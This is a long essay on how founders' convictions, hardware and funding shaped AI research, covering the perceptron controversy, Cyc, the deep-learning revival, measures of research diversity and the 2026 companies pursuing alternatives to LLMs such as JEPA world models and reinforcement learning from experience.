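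Bell Laboratories, where Pierce was a senior research manager, stopped its work on speech recognition. Furui writes that the work resumed several years later under Itakura, a visiting researcher from the Japanese telephone company NTT. Church (2011), in *A Pendulum Swung Too Far*, says that the letter also discouraged funding elsewhere. But the Pentagon's research agency (ARPA, later DARPA) started a large speech programme in 1971, two years after the letter. Pierce's conviction seems to have stopped the work in the laboratory where he had authority, but to have had much less effect on funders who did not answer to him.

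Computing power explains the slow progress of both fields better than Pierce does. He was right that a listener needs to know a great deal about language, but he didn't foresee that a machine could get much of that knowledge from statistics. Sutton says that in a DARPA competition in the 1970s, statistical methods, which used far more computation, beat methods based on human knowledge of speech. Language research changed later, in the 1990s, and Church, who helped lead the change, says the most immediate reason was the supply of text. In the early 1980s a collection of one million words was considered large, and ten years later many laboratories had hundreds of millions. More funding in 1967 could not have bought the computers or the text.

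### *Perceptrons* and the decline of neural networks

In July 1958 Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, and the US Navy's research office presented the perceptron, an early neural network, to the press. A computer simulation of it learned to tell whether a square was on the left or right of its field of view, and was correct in 97 of 100 trials. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected later versions to walk, talk, reproduce and be conscious of their existence. For *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991), Olazaran interviewed many of the people involved in the dispute that followed. Minsky, who had been at school with Rosenblatt and had worked on neural networks, became the perceptron's leading critic. In the early 1960s he and Papert, a mathematician, began *Perceptrons*, a book on what perceptrons could not do, which they published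 in 1969.

The simplest case is a function called exclusive-or, which should give 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Take a network with two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, which connect directly to one output unit. The connections have weights *w*₁ and *w*₂, and the output unit fires (gives 1) if

*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ > θ

where θ is a threshold. To compute exclusive-or, the network has to satisfy four conditions at once:

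| *x*₁ | *x*₂ | Correct output | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 ≤ θ |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | *w*₁ > θ |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | *w*₂ > θ |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≤ θ |

Adding the two middle conditions gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ > 2θ. Since θ is at least 0, 2θ is at least θ, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ must be greater than θ. The last condition requires the opposite. No choice of weights and threshold meets all the conditions, so training cannot find one. On a graph, the two inputs that should give 1 lie at opposite corners of a square, and no straight line can separate them from the other two corners.

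Adding one "hidden" unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. Suppose this unit fires only when both inputs are 1 and connects to the output with a weight of −2. With *w*₁ = *w*₂ = 1 and a threshold of 0.5, a single active input gives a total of 1, so the output fires. Two active inputs give 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so the output does not fire.

Researchers knew long before 1969 that single-layer networks had limits. In a 1961 review, J. K. Hawkins used exclusive-or to illustrate them and wrote that networks with more layers could compute any such function. But nobody in the field had a reliable rule for training the hidden units. The theorems in *Perceptrons* (1969) went beyond exclusive-or to problems such as connectedness (whether a figure is all in one piece). On networks with several layers, however, *Perceptrons* offered only an "intuitive judgement" that extending the perceptron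 to them would be "sterile", and called this an important research problem.

Minsky said in 1981 that there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons and that his book with Papert "put a stop to those". Olazaran's interviews suggest that most of the decline came before the book. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford University spent years trying and failing to train networks with several layers, and by about 1966 had moved to adaptive filters, which use a similar learning rule to clean up signals. Widrow said he switched because of the lack of success, and that what Minsky and Papert proved was "pretty much irrelevant" to the more complicated networks his group had studied. The group at Stanford Research Institute ran out of money in about 1966 and turned to symbolic AI.

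Rosenblatt carried on, but with little support. Marvin Denicoff, who handled AI grants at the Navy's research office, told Olazaran that Rosenblatt failed to attract more money "well before" the book came out. The office gave grants of around $40,000–50,000. ARPA could give hundreds of thousands or even millions, but it preferred symbolic AI. American science funding overall grew more slowly from about 1965, and Congress then required military research to show a direct military use. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971, on his 43rd birthday.

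*A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (Olazaran, 1996) argues that people came to read Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons* as a proof against all neural networks because symbolic AI had by then acquired the laboratories, money and authority. Minsky and Papert were still partly responsible, because Minsky had been making the book's main arguments in public since the late 1950s, and both men later said they had wanted to stop neural network research from taking up funding. Olazaran concludes that their arguments had already done damage by the mid-1960s and that the book was the final push.

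Olazaran belongs to a school of sociology that refuses on principle to explain the end of a scientific dispute by the winner's technical superiority, so his account may give technical causes too little weight. In his own interviews, three groups describe trying and failing to train networks with several layers, which is a good technical explanation. But these failures don't explain why so few Americans tried again in the 1970s, while researchers such as Teuvo Kohonen in Finland and Kunihiko Fukushima in Japan continued. Stephen Grossberg, who worked on neural networks at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology from 1967 to 1975, recalled "political hostility" from Minsky and Papert there. Their book probably did more to prolong the decline in neural network research than to start it.

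On the hardware explanation, AI research would not have gone very differently without the founders' convictions. Marshall Yovits, who had first funded Rosenblatt at the Navy, thought that the technology to carry out Rosenblatt's ideas did not exist and that building a large machine would have been pointless. Some of the missing mathematics did exist. Hooker dates the invention of backpropagation, the training rule eventually adopted for neural networks, to 1963. If a well-funded Rosenblatt had come across it, researchers might have had small multilayer networks ten or fifteen years earlier, but they would still have lacked computers that could train large ones. The funders' explanation also fits the timing, because an agency that wanted practical results by 1970 had little reason to choose perceptrons.

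Prestige may have mattered more in protecting symbolic AI than in attacking its rival. Funding for AI fell sharply in the early 1970s but never vanished from the universities. According to a keynote on Dreamsongs, the website of the computer scientist Richard Gabriel, funders "tend to be fans of particular researchers, like McCarthy and Minsky". Rosenblatt had such a fan in Yovits at the Navy's research office, but he did not find another after Yovits left.

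### Hinton, LeCun, Bengio and the revival

Backpropagation became widely known in 1986, and neural networks were fashionable again for several years. They had some commercial success. LeCun's group at Bell Laboratories, for example, built a network that read handwritten amounts on bank cheques. But by the early 2000s most machine learning researchers preferred other statistical methods, which were easier to analyse and often worked better on the small datasets of the time.

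Hinton had been working on neural networks since the 1970s and had moved to Toronto in 1987 with support from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR). In 2004 CIFAR agreed to fund a programme that he would direct, called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception. It was small, and mainly brought LeCun, Bengio and other scattered researchers together regularly. Hinton, LeCun and Bengio already had university posts and could have continued without it, but it gave their students some reason to think the subject had a future.

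AlexNet's win in the 2012 ImageNet contest changed most people's minds. Programs in the contest trained on about 1.2 million labelled examples, then sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. They made an error when the right category was not among their five best guesses. AlexNet, a network built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, had an error rate of 15.3 percent, about 40 percent lower than the runner-up's 26.2 percent. The runner-up used older methods, which had made no progress since the best entry of 2011 had an error rate of 25.8 percent.

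Krizhevsky trained AlexNet in less than a week on two gaming GPUs. Hooker calls the arrival of such chips a "hardware fluke", and the strongest evidence for this is how much they cut costs. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later another team did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs. The older hardware could evidently do the job, but almost no university could afford enough of it. Without GPUs, deep learning would have depended on a handful of rich companies, or waited for ordinary processors to become much cheaper.

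Other researchers were also training neural networks on GPUs. Hooker cites work from 2004, 2006 and 2010 by people outside the Canadian programme, and in 2011 Dan Cireşan and colleagues in Switzerland got strong image-recognition results with deep networks on GPUs. If Hinton, LeCun and Bengio had all given up in 1995, somebody else would probably have had a similar success within a few years of 2012, though they would have had fewer tools to work with. The Swiss networks used LeCun's convolutional design, and Krizhevsky and Sutskever were Hinton's students. The persistence of a few people seems to have brought the result forward, although nobody can say by how many years.

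Sutton's explanation predicts the same outcome, but on the grounds that a learning method was bound to overtake handmade image features once computation was cheap enough. It explains the timing less well. Other learning methods had the same computers in 2012, and neural networks won partly because they kept improving with more data and more layers. Hinton and his colleagues had believed this would happen when there was little evidence for it. The explanation based on funders is the weakest of the three here, since most funders had shown little interest. CIFAR was an exception, and it was backing particular people as much as an approach.

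In 2017, when Hinton was probably the most famous person in the field, he and two colleagues published capsule networks, a new design meant to fix known weaknesses of convolutional networks. Capsule networks ran reasonably well on ordinary processors, but Hooker, citing a 2019 paper by Paul Barham and Michael Isard, reports that their performance fell sharply on GPUs and on Google's own AI chips. Few researchers switched to them. Researchers may simply have thought the idea was not good enough, but Hinton's fame did not make up for the difficulty of running it.

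The same chips that helped neural networks may now be holding back other designs. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that hardware tuned for transformers, the network design behind LLMs, could lead developers to neglect alternatives such as text diffusion, which drafts a whole passage roughly and then refines it. LeCun, who once benefited from the hardware lottery, has since started a company to pursue an approach other than LLMs.

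### Douglas Lenat and Cyc

Lenat made his name in the 1970s with a program that searched for interesting mathematical concepts. He thought that expert systems were brittle because they lacked common sense. He liked to cite a program for diagnosing skin diseases that was given a description of a rusty old car and concluded that the car had measles. His remedy was Cyc, a project whose staff would enter common sense by hand in a logical language. They would record the everyday facts that encyclopedias leave out because every reader knows them, such as that a person cannot be in two places at once, and an inference engine would draw conclusions from them. Once Cyc had enough of these facts, Lenat expected it to learn the rest by reading.

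Cyc began in 1984 at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, a Texas-based research consortium of American companies. Olazaran describes the consortium as part of the American response to Japan's Fifth Generation project, a ten-year, $850 million government computing programme launched in 1981 with an emphasis on symbolic AI. So Cyc got its initial funding partly because of alarm about Japan, and Lenat's reputation helped him get the money. In 1994 he moved the project into its own company, Cycorp, which relied on contracts with government agencies and businesses.

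In 1986 Lenat estimated that the job would take about 250,000 rules and 350 person-years of work. By 2017 Cyc held about 24.5 million rules and facts, nearly a hundred times as many, and had taken well over 1,000 person-years. Lenat was still working on it when he died in 2023. Outside estimates put the total at roughly $200 million and 2,000 person-years.

Cyc produced some useful software. The Cleveland Clinic used it to let medical researchers question its heart surgery records in ordinary English, and a drug company used it to manage technical vocabulary. But it did not reach the point of learning mainly by reading, which had been the reason for entering so much knowledge by hand. Cycorp kept most of the system private and published few results on standard tests, so outsiders have found it hard to judge how much progress it made.

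Hardware does not explain this failure well. In 1984 symbolic AI had the languages that suited it best, and companies were selling computers designed to run LISP. The market for those machines collapsed in 1987, but ordinary processors run logical inference well enough, and they became thousands of times faster during Cyc's lifetime.

Sutton's explanation fits much better. His examples are games, speech and vision, but Cyc matches the pattern he describes more closely than any of them. Faster computers let Cyc draw conclusions more quickly, but they could not help people write rules faster, and the writing was the bottleneck. An LLM gets its everyday knowledge, along with many errors, from text that people had already written for other purposes, so it can turn more computation directly into more knowledge. The rule-writing bottleneck would have stopped Cyc sooner if Lenat had been less determined.

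Funders kept Cyc going but never invested heavily in it. The $200 million spent over 39 years comes to about $5 million a year, too little to take much away from other approaches. Cyc would almost certainly not have existed on this scale without Lenat, so his conviction decided what a few dozen employees worked on for decades. But it did not keep other researchers in symbolic AI, and most of them had moved to statistical methods by 2000, 16 years after Cyc began.

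### The researchers nobody remembers

Lenat and Hinton each had a theory about intelligence that most colleagues thought unpromising, stuck to it for decades, and found a patient backer. Because both persisted, persistence alone can't show which of them was right. Far more people know Hinton's story, as one would expect if the winners shape a field's history.

A fair test would take everyone who was loyal to an unfashionable approach in, say, 1985 and count how many turned out to be right. Nobody seems to have done this. In the closest study, by Bao and colleagues, persistent researchers had, if anything, slightly less impact. *Future of Computational Linguistics* (2021) observes that the seeds of the next dominant fashion can always be found in research communities that seem marginal. That may well be true, but most marginal communities may stay marginal, so it doesn't show that any given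 one has a good chance of becoming the next fashion.

Denicoff, a funder, said he had often heard researchers plead for "one more year, I would have done it, just one more million dollars". Some of them may have been right, but he could not have told which. He also thought that any programme makes 80 or 90 percent of its progress in its first few years. A funder who acted on that belief would have been right to drop Cyc in 1990 but wrong to drop neural networks.

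Histories of AI also tend to leave out people who gave up their approach, although several of them did very well. The learning rule that Widrow and his student Marcian Hoff had devised for neural networks was used in telephone echo cancellers and modems, and Widrow won a major engineering prize for that work in 1986. Hoff left for Intel and became known as an inventor of the microprocessor. The group at Stanford Research Institute went on to build Shakey, one of the best-known early robots. Rosenblatt, who stayed with neural networks, spent his last years on a perceptron called Tobermory, which he hoped would see a mouse run across the room and say so aloud. He was right that networks of simple units could learn to do such things, but the necessary hardware was decades away.

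The hardware lottery argument has a similar problem. Its best example is neural networks, and people recognise that hardware held them back only because they succeeded once suitable hardware became available. Ideas that never got suitable hardware leave no such evidence, so they look the same as bad ideas. Hooker admits that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

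Even people who knew this history well could not use it to predict which approach would succeed next. In 2011, Church noted that language research had swung between statistics and rules about every twenty years, and suggested that rules might return in the 2010s. He worried that his generation had won so completely that there was "no longer much room for anything else". The field did make room for another approach about a year later, but that approach was neural networks.

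## How narrow is AI research now, and who is backing something other than LLMs?

After 2012, neural networks took over much of the field, and some researchers began to worry that other methods were being neglected. In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2022) tried to measure this using 1.84 million papers from arXiv, a website where scientists share work before peer review. The papers run only to August 2020, so the study describes the field just before LLMs became famous.

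### Diversity before LLMs

Klinger and colleagues picked out the AI papers by subject category and vocabulary. They then used a program that groups words into topics by how often the words appear in the same abstracts. It found 750 topics, such as advertising clicks and MRI scans, and the researchers discarded 193 as too generic or too hard to interpret.

They calculated three kinds of diversity. Balance is high when papers spread evenly across topics. Weitzman diversity depends on how different the topics are from one another, however few papers each one has. Rao-Stirling diversity combines the two:

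Δ = Σ *p*ᵢ *p*ⱼ *d*ᵢⱼ

Here *p*ᵢ and *p*ⱼ are the shares of papers on two different topics, and *d*ᵢⱼ is the distance between the topics, which is large if they rarely appear in the same paper. The sum counts every pair twice, once in each order. Suppose a field has only two topics, 0.8 apart. With half the papers on each, the score is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The score drops to 0.144 if one topic grows to 90 percent of the papers, and to 0.1 if the papers stay evenly split but the distance between the topics shrinks to 0.2.

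Balance and Rao-Stirling diversity rose strongly after 2012 and stopped rising in about 2017. Weitzman diversity mostly levelled off earlier. The results were broadly similar when Klinger and colleagues changed their definition of an AI paper, used a different program to identify topics, or drew the same number of papers from each year. So deep learning at first made AI research more varied, but diversity then stagnated, with hints of a decline. An index based on each topic's share of papers can stay flat while the amount of work on almost every topic grows, which may well have happened here, since 60 percent of the AI papers dated from after 2018.

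Companies' research was narrower than other research. Klinger and colleagues repeatedly sampled 1,000 papers with a company author and 1,000 without, and the company papers scored lower on every version of every diversity measure. Companies concentrated on language, vision, recommendation systems and the hardware for deep learning, and did relatively little on symbolic methods, health or ethics.

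A comparison of 188 individual organisations gives weaker evidence that companies do narrower research than other organisations. Only five of its 18 estimates of the gap differ clearly from zero, though all five show companies as narrower. Stanford, Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology were among the narrowest organisations, alongside Google and Microsoft. Chasing the same results as everyone else at the front of the field may therefore narrow research as much as the profit motive does.

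Papers with a company author received about 26 citations on average, and other papers about 14. After adjusting for topic, year and number of institutions, Klinger and colleagues still found that papers with a company author received roughly twice as many citations. They suggest that companies may be drawing other researchers towards their own narrow range of subjects, but they did not test whether researchers change topic after citing a company's papers or joining a company.

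### Why few people pay for variety

Klinger and colleagues attribute the pressure towards a single approach to economics rather than to anyone's convictions. Part of their explanation is economies of scale, since an approach costs a great deal to develop and little to reuse. Every new user also adds to the head start in equipment and skills that Shah and colleagues describe. A chance event early on can then determine which approach becomes dominant. Klinger and colleagues cite the light-water nuclear reactor, which became the standard design because of early military demand, although it was less suitable for civilian use.

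AI research is also narrow because variety is a public good, which people can benefit from without paying for it. If the main approach fails, everyone gains from having an alternative ready, but only those who kept it alive have paid for it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rival approach has a one in twenty chance of being needed, and would then be worth $100 billion to the world and $2 billion to its developer. The expected benefit is $5 billion for the world but only $100 million for the developer. A programme costing $1 billion would therefore be well worth funding for the world's sake, but a company that funded it could expect to lose $900 million.

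Founders' loyalty to their own methods can help the rest of the field. A founder who overrates a neglected approach will fund it when a clear-headed investor would not, which provides some insurance if LLMs fall short.

Klinger and colleagues concede that some variety is wasteful, since academics may stick with an old method out of inertia or because they lack the skills and equipment for a better one. They are also wary of asking governments to fix the problem, because officials have their own reasons to back whatever works now, know less than the researchers who apply to them for funding, and have smaller budgets than large technology companies.

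### The share of papers about LLMs

Newer studies count papers about LLMs instead of measuring diversity. *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used a small language model to process the titles and abstracts of 168,331 papers from 77 computer science conferences. The number about LLMs rose from 503 in 2019 to 7,109 in 2024. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) searched for the phrase "language model" among keywords from 80,814 papers at five leading AI conferences. It found fewer than 340 matching papers a year up to 2022, 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025.

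The most recent figure comes from a personal blog post, PIRA Blog's *What ICLR 2026 Is Really About* (2026), which classified 5,410 posters at ICLR, one of the largest machine learning conferences. It found that 2,260 concerned LLMs or other "foundation models", which are large networks that people adapt to many tasks. The number of posters is close to the official count of 5,355 accepted papers (ICLR, 2026).

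| Papers counted | Year | Share about LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Language conferences (Xia and colleagues) | 2024 | Over 60% |
| Machine learning conferences (Xia and colleagues) | 2024 | About 20% |
| Computer vision conferences (Xia and colleagues) | 2024 | About 10% |
| Five leading AI conferences (Khanbayov and Kurban) | 2025 | 19% |
| ICLR, including other foundation models (PIRA Blog) | 2026 | 42% |

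The definitions differ too much for the rows to show a trend. A keyword search misses papers that use an LLM but don't contain the keywords, while "foundation model" includes some networks that have little to do with language. But even by the broadest count, more than half of the ICLR posters are about something other than LLMs.

The figures from Khanbayov and Kurban also show that other research has grown alongside LLMs. Papers without the "language model" keyword rose from about 8,400 in 2022 to about 16,100 in 2025, but their share fell because papers about LLMs grew far faster. Some older subjects did stop growing. At ACL, the main conference on language processing, papers on machine translation peaked at 64 in 2019 and have been flat since 2022. Reinforcement learning grew from 138 papers in 2017 to 1,202 in 2025, although part of the recent growth comes from its use in training LLMs.

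Part of the rise in the share of LLM papers at machine learning conferences comes from language researchers changing where they publish. According to *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026), they placed about 4 percent of their papers at general machine learning conferences before LLMs, and 31 percent by 2025. The rise therefore does not mean that an equal number of machine learning researchers dropped other topics.

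*Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) cites figures showing that companies produced all ten of the largest AI models of 2023, and that 70 percent of new PhD graduates in AI go straight into industry. But universities have also turned to LLMs. Xia and colleagues found that Google and other companies published the most LLM papers until the early 2020s, when universities such as Tsinghua overtook them.

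There is much less research on the main alternatives to LLMs. Khanbayov and Kurban counted 40 papers with the keyword "world model" in 2025, about 0.2 percent of the total, although that was four times as many as in 2024. Several alternatives have attracted far more money than such a small share of papers would suggest, mostly because of who leads them.

### LeCun's case against LLMs

LeCun accepts that LLMs are useful. According to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), he thinks they handle sequences of symbols well but will not lead to real intelligence, because text contains too little of what an animal or a child learns by looking. He says a four-year-old has taken in more information about the world through sight than the largest chatbot has from all the text online. He also argues that an intelligent system has to foresee the results of its actions, which is what he means by a world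 model. Other people use the term more loosely. In ABC News' *Top developers are pivoting from chatbots to physical AI* (2026), the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li calls it one of the "most overloaded terms in AI today".

Some experiments support him. Jiang's Chinese survey of world models, *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026), describes a 2024 study in which researchers trained a language model on turn-by-turn directions for New York taxis. The model gave sensible routes but did badly when the researchers asked for a detour. It had apparently learned what directions look like without learning a usable map.

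In lectures from 2023 onwards LeCun also argued that an LLM's errors must accumulate. If each token (a word or piece of a word) has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability

*P* = (1 − *e*)ⁿ

If *e* is one in a thousand, a 1,000-token answer has a 37 percent chance of being right, and a 10,000-token answer has almost none. But the formula holds only if the model never corrects its mistakes. Developers have since trained LLMs to check and revise long chains of reasoning, so this part of his case is weaker than it was.

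LeCun also disputes the goal. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, argues that human intelligence isn't general and that researchers should stop aiming for "artificial general intelligence". It proposes judging a system by how quickly it learns new tasks that matter, and concludes that this standard points to world models. Once again, a founder has chosen both an approach and the test for judging it. The test is reasonable, but under it a system gets no credit for performing a task well if it needed a huge amount of training to do so.

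### How JEPA works

LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It assumes that most details of a scene are impossible to predict and not worth predicting. A person who sees a glass slide off a table expects it to break but does not foresee where each splinter will land. A system that has to predict every pixel of the next video frame must guess where the splinters will land.

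A JEPA has two main parts. An encoder, *E*, turns an image *x* into a list of numbers called a representation. A predictor, *P*, takes that representation, and in some versions an action *a*, and guesses the representation of what comes next. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the error

‖*P*(*E*(*x*), *a*) − *E*(*x*′)‖²

where *x*′ is the image that actually followed. The system compares one list of numbers with another, so it loses nothing by ignoring details that the encoder leaves out.

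If the encoder gives the same list of numbers for every image, the predictor is always right but the system has learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse and have several ways to prevent it, such as penalising outputs that hardly vary. A model that predicts pixels or words can't collapse in this way because its target is fixed in advance.

A trained JEPA can plan by trying out actions in its own predictions. Suppose a robot should put a cup on a shelf. The encoder turns a picture of the finished job into a goal representation, *g*. The system then considers a sequence of movements *a*₁ to *a*ₜ, uses the predictor to work out the representation *ŝ*ₜ that they would lead to, and searches for the sequence with the lowest cost:

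*C* = ‖*ŝ*ₜ − *g*‖²

The robot makes the first movement, looks again and repeats the search. A designer can add other terms to the cost function, such as a large penalty for coming too close to a person. An ordinary LLM has no separate cost function of this kind. It can write out a plan and criticise it, but it plans in the same stream of text as everything else.

The fullest public demonstration up to August 2026 was V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in June 2025. The system learned from videos by predicting the representation of each hidden region. Jiang writes that it learned how objects move without reproducing their details, but that nobody had clearly shown its representations to be rich enough for planning in open surroundings. Randall Balestriero, who works with LeCun, says the biggest unknown is whether an encoder has kept the information that a later plan will need, which a designer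 can't easily tell.

Newer results are mixed. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that papers published by LeCun's circle in May 2026 give JEPA's training target a firmer theoretical basis but show that current models are still brittle. In October, according to Cadot's *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM* (2026), LeCun and Balestriero reported that a small model with well-chosen training data formed a better picture of the world than an LLM 660 times its size. This is good evidence that size can't make up for unsuitable data, but weaker evidence about intelligence in general, because LeCun and Balestriero chose what counts as a good picture.

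World models can also work without JEPA. Google DeepMind's Dreamer 4 learned from recordings of people playing Minecraft, then practised in its own simulation of the game until it could mine diamonds, a task that takes thousands of actions. It learns to reproduce pixels, which LeCun considers a mistake, although it makes its predictions in a compressed form. Danijar Hafner, who led the project, doubts that a representation should discard as much as JEPA's does.

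### How learning from experience works

David Silver, who led the work on DeepMind's go-playing programs, and Richard Sutton object to LLMs for a different reason. They think LLMs are limited to roughly what people know because they learn mainly from what people have already written. In a 2025 essay, they argued that future systems would learn mostly by acting and observing the results.

The basic method is to compare successive predictions. The system keeps an estimate *V*(*s*) of how much reward it can expect from situation *s* onwards. After it acts, receives a reward *r* and finds itself in a new situation *s*′, it corrects the estimate:

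*V*(*s*) ← *V*(*s*) + α[*r* + γ*V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)]

The number α sets the size of the correction, and γ, usually a little below 1, makes distant rewards count for less. Suppose a go program estimates its chance of winning at 50 percent, makes a move, and raises the estimate to 80 percent after its opponent's reply. Nobody has won yet, so the reward *r* is 0. With α at 0.1 and γ at 1, the program raises its estimate for the earlier position from 0.50 to 0.53. It therefore learns before the game ends and without a human example. Over millions of games, such corrections carry information about wins and losses back to the opening moves, and the program chooses moves that lead to better positions more often.

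Sutton wants this learning never to stop. Developers normally fix an LLM's weights before they release it, so it does not learn from its users. If training continues, the network tends to overwrite old knowledge as it learns new things. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast about their new company, Oak Lab, Sutton calls this forgetting "totally curable". The proposed cure builds on continual backpropagation, which keeps resetting a few of the network's least useful units so that they can learn something new. Sutton estimates that LLMs amount to about a quarter of intelligence.

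Silver's record is the best argument for learning from experience, but it comes from games. A go program can play millions of games against itself because the rules are a perfect simulation of go. No comparable simulation exists for running a business or treating a patient, where each attempt is slow, mistakes can do serious harm and people disagree about what deserves a reward. Sutton and Javed accept the limits of simulation more fully than most people do. Their "big world hypothesis" is that the world is far more complicated than any simulator, and they call synthetic training data "a big mistake". If they are right, a successor to the go programs will have to learn from real events as they happen, which is much slower than learning from simulated games.

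LLM developers already use reinforcement learning heavily, so the dispute is largely about where to start. LLM developers start with human text, which gives the system enough knowledge to earn some rewards on its first attempts. Computer Weekly's *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* (2026) describes Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, as "anti-LLM" and calls the systems it wants to build "superlearners".

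### The new companies and their money

Much of the attention paid to alternatives to LLMs goes to five companies with famous founders. Ilya Sutskever, who helped build AlexNet and then co-founded OpenAI, started Safe Superintelligence in 2024. The company has kept its method secret, so it is unclear whether it is pursuing an alternative to LLMs, although Sutskever said in late 2025 that AI was returning from an age of scaling to an age of research. François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded Ndea in 2025 to work on program synthesis, in which a system searches for a short program that explains a few examples, with a neural network guiding the search.

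| Company | Founder | Method | Money | Public results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs | Yann LeCun | World models based on JEPA | $1.03 billion raised | Research papers by LeCun and collaborators |
| Ineffable Intelligence | David Silver | Reinforcement learning from the system's own experience | Valued at $5 billion | Hiring and a computing deal |
| Safe Superintelligence | Ilya Sutskever | Undisclosed | About $3 billion raised by April 2025 | None by the end of 2025 |
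| World Labs | Fei-Fei Li | World models that generate 3D scenes | $230 million raised in 2024 | Marble and Atlas |
| Ndea | François Chollet and Mike Knoop | Program synthesis guided by neural networks | Undisclosed at launch in 2025 | None by the end of 2025 |

Ineffable's $5 billion valuation is what investors think the company is worth, not money it can spend. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*, reports that the company wants to reach superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing programs. AMI has also said little publicly about its plans. Its vice president for world models said in September 2026 that it was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026). Investors seem to be paying mainly for the founders' records and arguments.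 These companies are the clearest current case of reputation widening the range of approaches, since an unknown researcher with the same plans would be unlikely to raise a billion dollars.

World Labs has shown the most, but it is also the closest to the mainstream. *Atlas* (2026) describes a model that can turn a few photographs into a consistent 3D scene, or produce up to a minute of video along a chosen camera path. The model is an autoregressive diffusion transformer. It uses the kind of network behind LLMs and generates each new piece from what came before. The company trained it on text, images, video and 3D data, and says it improves with more computation. Its data and output differ from an LLM's, but much of the method is the same. Jiang's stricter standard requires an agent to use a world model to foresee the results of its own actions. By that standard, World Labs' earlier product,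 Marble, is only a generator of 3D video.

These sums are small compared with the spending of the largest companies. For 2026, Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (October 2026). The total is about $740 billion, or $2 billion a day, so the four companies spend as much as AMI's entire funding in about half a day. If each of the five new companies had raised $3 billion, their combined $15 billion would be 2 percent of the total.

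However, the comparison exaggerates the gap between approaches. The $740 billion pays for data centres that serve ordinary cloud customers as well as LLMs, and the same machines can train other systems. Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*, reports that Ineffable itself chose to rent Nvidia's newest GPUs through Google's cloud service in June 2026. Alphabet also owns Google DeepMind, which built Dreamer 4, so some of the work on other approaches happens inside the companies that seem to have settled on LLMs.

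Some alternatives to LLMs cost almost nothing to try. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a program with no neural network that searches for short rules to explain visual puzzles. It solved 13 percent of the public problems in ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test, using about 30 seconds per problem on an ordinary processor. Combined with the previous year's best neural-network entry in a public contest, it reached about 32 percent. Case and Danger do not want the field to return to purely symbolic AI, but they showed that two people can still explore symbolic methods without a founder's permission or a data centre.

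### Meta's chief AI scientist and its LLMs

Meta is an unusually direct test of a founder's power, because it built LLMs while LeCun, its most famous scientist, was calling them a dead end. He set up Meta's AI research laboratory in 2013 and spent 12 years at the company, much of that time as chief AI scientist. Meta released the first of its Llama language models in February 2023 and followed it with larger ones. Some of the people who built the first Llama worked in the laboratory LeCun had founded.

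LeCun used his Turing Award, senior title, and public platform to argue against relying on LLMs. But Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, controlled the company's budget and wanted products that could compete with OpenAI's. Pierce's opposition to speech recognition likewise had most of its effect inside his own laboratory.

LeCun's reputation seems to have protected a minority approach at Meta without slowing the majority one. Meta funded research on JEPA for years, which produced V-JEPA 2, while its commercial effort went elsewhere. A junior researcher who told Meta that its main AI strategy was mistaken would probably not have received the same support.

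LeCun's case shows that a great reputation and a firm conviction are not enough to set the direction of a large company, even from the inside. But this is only one company, and he may not have tried very hard to stop Llama, since he thought LLMs made useful products and favoured publishing them openly. We can't tell what would have happened if he had threatened to resign in 2023.

In November 2025 LeCun told Zuckerberg he was leaving. At AMI he can decide what other people work on, which he could not do for most of Meta. He also now has a financial interest in arguing for an alternative to LLMs. Constantin (2026), in *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble*, points out that LeCun was promoting that alternative when he predicted a "big bubble explosion" unless AI companies raised their prices. The companies he criticises have a much larger financial interest in the opposite view.

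Some people who aren't following a famous scientist are also leaving LLM research. After more than seven years of studying LLMs, Louis Castricato gave up a doctorate at Brown University to found Overworld, which builds interactive game worlds. He told the Associated Press that fundamental research on LLMs was basically over and "now it's just applications." Ambitious newcomers can abandon an approach because it has become crowded and expensive, not just because it has stopped working.

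### What LLM-based systems achieved in 2026

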